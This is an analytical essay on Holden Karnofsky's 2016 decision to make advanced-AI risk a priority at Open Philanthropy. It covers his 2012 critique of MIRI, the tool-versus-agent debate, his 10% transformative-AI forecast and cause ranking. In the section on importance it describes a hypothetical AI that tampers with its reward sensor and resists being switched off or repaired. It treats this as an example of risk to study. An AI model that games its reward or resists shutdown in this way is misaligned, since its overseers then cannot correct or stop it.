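# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 decision to make advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy

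## From critic in 2012 to funder in 2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that the Open Philanthropy Project, the American grantmaker he co-founded, would make potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority for the year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he committed more of its senior staff's time to this cause than to any other. Four years earlier he had publicly declined to recommend the best-known charity working on the problem.

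Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, measurable results. In 2011 GiveWell announced a new arm, GiveWell Labs, for other kinds of giving. GiveWell later ran the arm in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The arm took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky left the organization in April 2024.

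Open Philanthropy chooses causes before it chooses grants. A focus area is a cause to which it commits staff and continuing grants. GiveWell wrote of "serious commitments (multiple years, substantial funding)" in its *Open Philanthropy Project update* of March 2015. Open Philanthropy judges causes by their importance (how many people the problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether useful work is possible).

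Karnofsky made his case in four posts during 2016. In *Hits-based giving* (4 April), he defended funding projects that will probably fail. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May), he forecast at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years. He announced the new priority later that month. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (6 September), he explained how his views had changed.

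### The case against the Singularity Institute

The charity he had turned down was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on making a powerful AI system's objectives match what people want, now known as the value alignment problem. Karnofsky had known its ideas since 2007 and never dismissed the subject. In a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He had doubts about the charity itself, which GiveWell's readers kept asking him about.

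Karnofsky (2012) answered them in full in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which began by restating the institute's argument in his own words. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, and it will reshape the world to score as highly as it can. People will not be able to stop it. Most possible utility functions leave out nearly everything people value, so the default result is catastrophe. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give the first AGI a utility function in reasonable harmony with human wishes.

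Karnofsky replied that even the careful version would probably end badly. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built its AGI, even if it had written what it believed was an airtight argument that the utility function was Friendly and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He pointed to cryptography, where after decades of practice researchers still discover that a security proof contains a mistake or rests on the wrong definition of security. An AGI might also have a sound utility function but a faulty model of the world, and the fault might stay hidden until the system had changed its surroundings a good deal. The institute's plan depended entirely on a theory that nobody could test first, and Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops,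 meaning repeated rounds of trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first work out which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that would score well. Google Maps is a tool. It plans routes far better than any person by scoring many of them on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the user can follow, change or ignore. It has no motive to trick anybody. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in practically all modern software, and so could choose to build a tool. A tool-AGI might then help researchers design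 a safe agent and let them experiment along the way. He thought that by assuming AGI would be an agent, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design.

His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. Specialised programs already outperformed people in one domain after another, and he expected them to transform the world, and people's understanding of AI, well before any sudden jump to general intelligence. By then, theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. This was separate from his 90% estimate of the chance of disaster if the institute switched its machine on. Together, the two estimates implied that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would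 raise the risk of human extinction.

Karnofsky listed several more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near, whether it would be so powerful, and whether it would attack people instead of bargaining with them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong. His criticism therefore depended heavily on his own three objections, particularly the one about tool AI.

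The rest of the post dealt with the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and the two famous supporters people cited to him, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its specific views. It had built no feedback loops, which it could have done, for example, by developing harmless but commercially useful software along the way. Its supporters considered themselves more rational than other people, on evidence he found thin. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

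Some supporters told him that none of this mattered, because with the future of humanity at stake even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging. He used the term for cases where he could say only that the probability seemed very low, because the whole story lacked serious empirical grounding, and where the argument relied entirely on the size of the hypothetical stakes. He was willing to act on low probabilities if he trusted the numbers. In the comments under his 2010 post for GiveWell, he had said that he would then spend money to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of a billion people dying early. The institute's leading figures also rejected the supporters' argument, and the term "Pascal's Mugging" came from their circle.

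He also conceded that he considered reducing the risk of global catastrophe, including human extinction, a relatively promising cause. GiveWell Labs planned to look into it. He advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

### The replies on tool AI

Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, had argued about the tool idea the year before, mostly by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn thought such a tool would be unstable because someone could turn it into an agent just by attaching a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next step and performs it. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting.

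Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the 2012 post at length. He noted that programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps, and that much software, from high-frequency trading programs to stability control, acts without human approval. His deeper objection concerned the tool's second step. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can check the prediction by eye. Requiring answers that people find understandable or satisfying gives the machine a new target, and new ways to go wrong, because explanations can steer people just as actions can. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

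Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, added a point about incentives: even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent. He had read Karnofsky's post in draft and took it well. He said the complaints were either correct or had never been answered clearly in writing by the institute, and he put the one about tool AI in the second group.

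Yudkowsky's argument about explanations seems the strongest of these. Karnofsky assumed that a safe tool could explain its reasoning in a way people could follow, but he had offered little support for that beyond the example of existing software. The replies did not persuade him in 2012. By his own account, he later changed his mind for a different reason that had to do with other people's opinions.

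### Why the experts were silent

The September 2016 post draws on a much longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In it, Karnofsky traces his old position to the question of why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. In 2012 he assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of credentialed experts is already handling it. The institute's staff did not seem to him to be that community. He presumed that the real experts, whoever they were, had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage.

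Karnofsky's friends in technical fields found the idea of tool AI intuitive, and nobody he spoke to at the institute had a good reply to it, so it became his best guess at what the silent experts were thinking. He used it both as an objection in its own right and as an explanation for the experts' silence.

Karnofsky began to have doubts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his team opened a brief investigation, and over the following months it interviewed senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. By June its working guess was that the field's inaction did not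 come from justified confidence.

That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control and pursue goals at odds with theirs. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out. He thought it was a clearer and more careful version of what the institute had been saying for years without much success, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the critics' published objections weak, and none that he saw from AI researchers resembled his distinction between tools and agents. That made the distinction seem less important and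 left the researchers' earlier silence unexplained.

The team then paused its work until a conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter signed by prominent machine learning researchers followed, calling for research to keep AI systems "robust and beneficial". Karnofsky concluded from reports of the meeting that his guess about strong hidden counterarguments had been wrong, though he did not read the broadly worded letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

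Technical developments also changed Karnofsky's view. He had always accepted that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see inside an advanced system, but he had thought both unlikely. Reinforcement learning made the first look probable. In this method, a system acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time, so it learns by executing actions, the step Karnofsky had wanted to leave out. Deep learning, in which programmers train a large network on data, made the second look probable, because the resulting program is a mass of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A trained network can be made to display its preferred action instead of performing it, but getting it to display its reasons is much harder, and the visible reasons were most of what had made his tool safe. Karnofsky did not give up on tools altogether, but he thought it more likely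 than before that the approach would prove infeasible. This brought him much closer to Yudkowsky's position, though by a different route.

By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. These risks involve both technical and social questions, don't bear on any recognisable near-term problem, and don't fit naturally into any branch of computer science. Nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and he didn't know of anyone who had clearly thought harder about the matter than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

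### When silence counts

Experts' silence is evidence against a claim only to the extent that they would be more likely to stay silent if the claim were false than if it were true. To use invented numbers, if experts would say nothing 90% of the time about a false claim but only 30% of the time about a true one, their silence cuts the odds that the claim is true to a third of what they were. If they have never considered the claim, they would say nothing 90% of the time in either case, and their silence would not change the odds.

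So experts' silence is informative only if they have looked at the question and would speak up if they found a problem. A structural engineer who has inspected a bridge and raises no concerns meets both conditions. Karnofsky's informants suggested that AI researchers in 2013 and 2014 met neither, because the arguments were new to many of them and the subject was slightly embarrassing. On that evidence, he was right to stop treating their silence as a judgment on the arguments.

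Discounting the silence removes a reason to doubt the claim, but any reason to believe it has to come from the arguments themselves. Until about 2011, Karnofsky had felt unqualified to judge these arguments, so he relied on what the experts seemed to think. Without experts to rely on, he had to depend much more on his own reading of Bostrom and the critics.

His team did look for the missing counterarguments. In its 2015 report on the cause, Open Philanthropy described "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, including the approaches to senior computer scientists. It judged an online debate about Bostrom's book representative of what it had found, and agreed with Russell that many of the critics missed the point. For example, they discussed machines with hostile emotions, when the worry was about machines faithfully pursuing a badly specified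 goal. This is better evidence than silence, since it comes from people who had at least engaged with the question, but it is still limited. An expert may have sound reasons for unconcern, based on long experience of what works and what doesn't, and never write them up as a systematic argument. People who travel to a conference on AI risk are also more likely than their colleagues to take it seriously.

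The same report contains a more doubtful step. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories of the open letter meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, Open Philanthropy took their signing without a public disclaimer as a sign of a general lack of engagement, which was also a reason to err on the side of concern. Treating both possibilities as grounds for concern is not quite a fallacy, because researchers could have examined the problem and explained in public why it needed no work, which presumably would have lowered the concern. But silence that had counted against the cause in 2012 now counted somewhat in its favour, and the later reading seems to me no safer than the earlier one.

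### The first grants, and how far he had been wrong

Open Philanthropy's remaining worry before committing money was that the developments that had persuaded Karnofsky might have persuaded other funders too, in which case the cause would no longer be neglected. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute was inviting research proposals for about $6 million of it. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and decided that good proposals would go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records a contribution of $1,186,000. Nearly 300 applicants had entered, and 37 projects won support, including one at MIRI. The projects' subjects ranged from teaching AI systems human preferences to the control of autonomous weapons.

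Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might contribute nothing useful, and that deep learning, one of the technologies that had helped change Karnofsky's mind, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It also gave the money partly to build goodwill. This was the first formal call for proposals in the field, and Open Philanthropy did not want able academics to come away discouraged.

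In 2016, Karnofsky distinguished between having been wrong and having been "mistaken". By "mistaken" he meant that he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, or that he had held his views out of stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status company, or bad logic. He knew of no good way to assess whether he had been mistaken, but he didn't feel that he had. He had understood the arguments he was rejecting, and it had taken new observations to change his mind. He acknowledged that other people had informed themselves better with comparable effort, and that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones.

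Karnofsky may have judged his own slowness too leniently. In the 2011 exchange, Tallinn had told him that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". Tallinn was partisan, but his remark contradicted the theory that experts were well informed but silent, and a few conversations with researchers could have tested it. Karnofsky's team began such conversations in earnest in 2014. He concluded from the delay that he should be slower to treat missing endorsements as a sign of a bad argument, and quicker to investigate ideas that sounded "wacky".

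He also resolved to give more weight to ideas that were attracting attention in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He had grown closer to the movement over the same years, and expected readers to ask whether his changing social circle had influenced him. In Open Philanthropy's longer document, he said it had, but called it "a relatively minor" factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but said he otherwise saw little of the movement's members outside work.

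That may be a fair account of social pressure, but it leaves out that friends were also a source of information. Karnofsky's impression of what AI researchers thought came largely from friends in the field describing their colleagues. The people around the 2015 grants were closely connected too. Muehlhauser, who had answered the 2012 post on the institute's behalf, was by then an analyst at GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Karnofsky had few independent ways to check what his friends said about their colleagues, though none of this shows that they were wrong.

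## Transformative AI and the estimate of at least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky had no experts to defer to, so he had to form his own view of how much AI might change the world, and how soon. He set it out in his background post of 6 May 2016. He wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have given it such a high priority.

### What counts as transformative

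Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether AI could lead to anything comparable. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

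Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which was meant to help people decide at some later date whether transformative AI had arrived. AI counts as transformative if it satisfies any one of three clauses:

- Science: AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
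- Jobs: AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at about the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

The science and jobs clauses concern what AI could do alone, even if people keep working alongside it. Karnofsky based his forecast on the detailed definition. Neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

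Most of the older terms describe a wide range of abilities. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence, in the sense Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, can perform any intellectual task that a person can. "High-level machine intelligence" can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect. A system that could read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them would be transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it could do little else. This mattered for the forecast because more kinds of system could meet the looser definition.

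Karnofsky expected that a system fitting any of the older terms would probably satisfy the jobs clause too. A footnote in his *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a repost of the same piece, allows for one exception, a system that costs more than human workers. He thought this exception was minor because computing usually gets cheaper quickly. He seems to have missed a bigger exception. Much of the world's paid work is physical, and a machine could match people at every intellectual task without being able to pick fruit or lay bricks.

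### What the two probabilities mean

Karnofsky estimated that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by May 2036, was at least 10%. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would produce an estimate of at least 1%, and so called that lower estimate highly robust.

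Karnofsky thought better evidence could plausibly lower the 10% estimate to as little as 1%, so the 1% was not a competing forecast. Both numbers are lower bounds, and he did not say how far above 10% the true chance might be.

### From surveys to a private list

Karnofsky looked first at expert predictions. The survey he considered most useful was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked leading AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer for 10% was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20-year period. He also thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI.

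He still gave the survey little weight. He believed the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. Their dates could be too early if people who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they extrapolated from the field's past progress without allowing for all the money and researchers now entering it. An average also gives no extra weight to the few researchers whose approach might work for nearly everything.

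Karnofsky found hardware trends even less informative, because a fast enough computer would still need the right program. Forecasters had tried to work out when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. He gathered that this might already have happened and that, if not, it had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years.

Recent results in deep learning impressed him more. In a yearly image-recognition contest, programs get five guesses at what each photograph shows. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before the contestants adopted deep learning, to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. The error rate in transcribing a standard set of recorded telephone conversations fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. These successes were narrow, and according to a footnote, the image-recognition programs generally did badly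 on images very unlike the ones in the contest.

Karnofsky was more interested in how many different tasks the same method had improved. Many people he spoke to assumed that every human skill needs its own algorithm, so that a machine scientist would need separate ones for reading papers, choosing questions and designing experiments. On that view, progress would be slow because each skill would require its own insight. Others suspected that the brain reuses a few algorithms, in which case a few general methods might be enough for AI. He thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, but that deep learning was some evidence for the second. He saw "a live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

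To judge how likely that was, he relied mainly on three technical advisers who were also close friends. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Over several months they drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices, and the six kept refining the list.

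Karnofsky did not publish the list, but he said it was not clearly long, though the group might have overlooked many problems. He thought several of the problems might share a solution or be solved by further improvements in deep learning. None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the brain itself. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several hard steps, some bound to be slow because of lengthy experiments and regulation. Together, the six researchers' views implied a chance of 10% or more.

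Karnofsky named unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data, as one problem that might slow progress dramatically. The large language models of the following years learned mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels, so he was right not to count on a slowdown.

### False alarms and Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky accepted that AI researchers had been too optimistic during at least one earlier period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed their forecasts at the time. But he found little sign of similar over-optimism since the 1970s, and concluded that one episode was not enough reason to heavily discount the views of researchers in 2016. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI forecasters are always too optimistic. It is less reassuring about his own method, since he admitted that it might have failed during that earlier period.

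He also considered the objection that such an extreme claim needs extremely strong evidence. He replied that two comparable transitions had happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, and that each had arguably made another more likely by speeding up innovation. The strength of this reply depends on the period counted. Two revolutions in 10,000 years imply a chance of about 0.4% in any 20 years, while one in 300 years implies nearly 7%. To reach 10%, the evidence about AI would have to multiply the odds by about 28 from the lower figure, but only by about one and a half from the higher one. Both starting points favor his estimate, since they count revolutions of any kind, not just those that AI might cause.

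Karnofsky had rejected appeals to tiny chances of enormous payoffs as Pascal's Mugging, so he had to explain why this was different. He still thought being unable to prove a probability very low was no reason to call it reasonably high. But he had now put a great deal of effort into investigating the question, and the results could have lowered his estimate. His estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower odds. He would also have thought differently if the surveys had given later dates, or if hardware had clearly been decades away from matching the brain.

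He added that 10% was high enough for him to tell apart from other probabilities. He gave examples of dramatic developments that he rated at 5% or less over the same 20 years, including stem-cell meat that could compete with ordinary meat and a cancer drug that worked extremely well against many kinds of cancer. In footnotes, he excluded cases where AI was the main cause. He thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further work, or new information, to bring his estimate below 10%.

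His point that the investigation could have come out differently is the most convincing of these, because in a true Pascal's Mugging no finding would make much difference. The 5% examples at least show that he did not give 10% to every exciting technology. Elsewhere in the post, he slipped back towards the reasoning he rejected. Shortly after saying that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood at all, he wrote that an estimate below 10% would have "no solid justification I can identify", but the same would then be true of an estimate above 10%.

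### The evidence nobody else could see

Karnofsky said he did not expect to convince his readers. He thought outsiders could check his account of the surveys, but that the surveys alone would not justify his view. A reader who had the list of core open problems could not easily tell whether it was a good one. Karnofsky trusted it because he trusted the people who wrote it, and the only ways he could think of for a reader to reach the same view were to build similar relationships with researchers or to become an expert.

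A grantmaker can reasonably act on private knowledge, as investors and employers do, but much of this knowledge came from the same few people. The advisers helped to write the list, gave their own odds, and told Karnofsky what the rest of the field believed. They also helped to choose the examples of progress in deep learning, by saying which results had most surprised academic researchers. One shared bias could therefore affect all of this evidence. Karnofsky had worried that survey respondents were too enthusiastic about AI, and the same worry applies to young researchers at the forefront of deep learning. He acknowledged that his advisers were not a representative sample. He had discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other researchers and saw few signs that they considered the conclusions clearly unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short.

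Some of the reasoning later became public. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra wrote a report on how much computing power it might take to train transformative AI, and in 2021, Tom Davidson wrote one that based its estimates on the history of other technologies. Both are in a list of staff writings that Open Philanthropy compiled in 2024. Outsiders could examine these reports, but only years after the decision.

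In 2016, the 10% estimate could have seemed too high or too low. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but could find no systematic argument for the view. The survey, however, suggested that 10% was cautious. If the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 10% by 2024, the chance of transformative AI, which is easier to achieve, should have been higher than that by 2036.

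### The forecast in December 2026

Just over half of the 20 years has now passed, and AI has come closest to satisfying the science clause. In 2016 Karnofsky understood that researchers had found it hard to combine deep learning with logical reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

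Developing a technology takes more than solving set problems, though. Scientists also have to choose questions, run experiments and decide which results matter. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the results of six models on 11 tasks as "not yet". The leading models averaged 65% of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the next round, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. It seems that AI can now solve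 some very hard, precisely stated problems but still does an ordinary research job worse than a competent employee.

AI research itself is the most disputed case. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find that some parts of the work were automated with people still involved. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He did not go as far as saying that the process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

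Outside researchers found a clearer effect at Anthropic, which Amodei now heads. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

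None of this satisfies the science clause, because nobody has shown that AI can do all of the scientists' work alone. People remain involved at Google, but this does not prove that AI needs them, since a company may keep them involved only for safety. The clause also requires AI to develop "another technology", so AI that only builds better AI would not count until its successors invented something else or drove a transition themselves.

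The jobs clause is further from being met, although some people now say that artificial general intelligence has arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had said so. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there, but his test was whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He pointed out that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. The jobs clause covers farm workers, builders and nurses as well as programmers. The alternative test, half of the world's wages, is easier for AI because office work tends to pay better, but Epoch's results suggest that the models cannot yet do office work unsupervised either. Cost is probably not the obstacle, since Claude Fable 5.2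 costs $40 per million tokens of output, which is several hundred thousand words.

No AI-centred technology has yet driven a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. But people living through the early industrial revolution could not have known how far it would go, and observers disagree about whether a similar transition has begun. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between people who expect AI research to be fully automated and people who see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

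The forecast has more than nine years left to run, but recent progress is already some evidence about whether 10% was a sensible number. If someone starts at 10% and revises the estimate correctly as news comes in, it should reach 50% no more than one time in five, because otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. Anyone who now thinks transformative AI by 2036 is more likely than not should therefore suspect that a flat 10% was too low. Karnofsky allowed for this by saying "at least". A sceptic who started at 1% and now thinks the same has a stronger reason to doubt their original estimate, since it should reach 50% no more than one time in fifty.

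## Why AI was ranked above other causes

When Karnofsky made AI a major priority, he was committing staff time more than money. He wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants to make that year, and senior staff time was scarcer than funds. He normally preferred causes that offered plenty of ready-made grants and took up little staff time, and AI met neither criterion. But he thought that a year of concentrated work would make it much easier to find good grants later. He planned to review progress after about a year and decide again how to divide the time. If the decision turned out to be a mistake, Open Philanthropy's leaders would have lost roughly a year of attention that they could have given to other work.

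Karnofsky argued for prioritizing AI using Open Philanthropy's usual three criteria. He rated its importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high and its tractability as only reasonable.

### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do good on balance, whether or not it became transformative. He looked forward to benefits such as better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster science. He also expected that if transformative AI were approaching, many people would see the dangers and work to reduce them. But he thought a few possible outcomes were bad enough to count as global catastrophes.

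Some of these were misuse risks, in which people use AI to cause harm. AI might speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, and an authoritarian government or a terrorist group might get hold of it. Karnofsky called the potential damage "nearly limitless". Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on the cause had given a more specific example. If one country expected another to hand its military strategy to an advanced AI system, that expectation might destabilize nuclear deterrence. Amodei had told the team that this could be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

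Accident risk is harm from an AI system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Karnofsky's example started from a reinforcement learning system built by DeepMind, Google's AI lab, that learned to play many Atari video games very well, with the game score as its reward. That system could do little except press buttons, but a more capable one acting in the wider world might find another way to score. It could alter the sensor that reports its reward so that the sensor always showed the maximum, then stop people from switching it off or repairing the sensor for as long as possible. This would formally be a correct solution, because the programmers told the system to maximise the reward signal, but it is probably not what they wanted.

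Testing might not reveal the fault. The system might find the trick only once it was quite sophisticated and had access to a lot of real-world data, so it could behave well in the laboratory and go wrong after its makers had given it more to do. Unwanted behaviour can also be hard to tell from clever behaviour, and if institutions were racing to deploy powerful systems, they might not take the time to check.

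The danger in this example comes from the system resisting being shut down, which takes much more skill than setting its own reward to the maximum. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had cited reward-setting as a reason to doubt that AI would cause a catastrophe, since a machine might do that and nothing worse. Its 2015 report also said that a system would probably have to reason about a very wide range of subjects, and act on its own plans, before people could lose control of it in this way. Narrower AI might transform the world first, and progress might be slow enough to give warning, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone.

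Karnofsky also had doubts about the size of the risk. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. The people he consulted disagreed widely about the risk, and he could imagine changing his mind within a year or so.

Karnofsky gave lower priority to economic harm, such as automation that increases inequality and leaves many people with worse jobs. He expected it to develop gradually, giving people time to respond. He also thought it was less extreme than misuse or accidents, and somewhat less neglected.

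### Do the stakes outweigh the discount?

Karnofsky claimed that the stakes of AI were so much higher than those of any US policy cause Open Philanthropy had looked at that they more than made up for AI having only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. He didn't put a number on the stakes, but to make up for those odds, they would have to be more than ten times as high as those of a cause that was certain to matter.

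If a rival cause is certain to matter, and an hour of work would solve the same fraction of either problem, AI is the better choice when its stakes multiplied by the chance that it matters are greater than the rival's stakes. AI's stakes must therefore be more than ten times the rival's if that chance is 10%, and more than a hundred times if it is 1%. Karnofsky was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

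This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the chance that transformative AI arrives and does no great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival cause would certainly kill 10 million people, that an AI catastrophe would kill all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, and that transformative AI would have a 5% chance of ending in such a catastrophe. If the chance of transformative AI is 10%, the expected loss is 37 million lives, well above the rival's 10 million, but if the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only 3.7 million. On these numbers, the 1% bound would not have been enough to put AI first, though a donor who also counted future generations would get a much larger figure in both cases.

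The calculation is unfair to AI because it gives no credit for preparing for AI that arrives after 2036. It is more generous to AI in assuming that work on either cause is equally effective. If an hour spent on AI solved only a hundredth as much of the problem as an hour spent on the rival cause, AI's stakes would have to be more than a thousand times as large for it to rank higher, even with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The ranking therefore depended heavily on tractability, the criterion on which Karnofsky thought AI was weakest.

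Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments that might change the world, including biology that could modify human bodies and brains, extremely cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, social science that could change how people think and live, pandemics, worst-case climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or culture. He didn't think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, which were already a focus area. He thought AI was fairly unusual in combining striking recent progress with a plausible path to transformation and no clear obstacles, and that unexpected progress in AI could speed up almost all the other developments.

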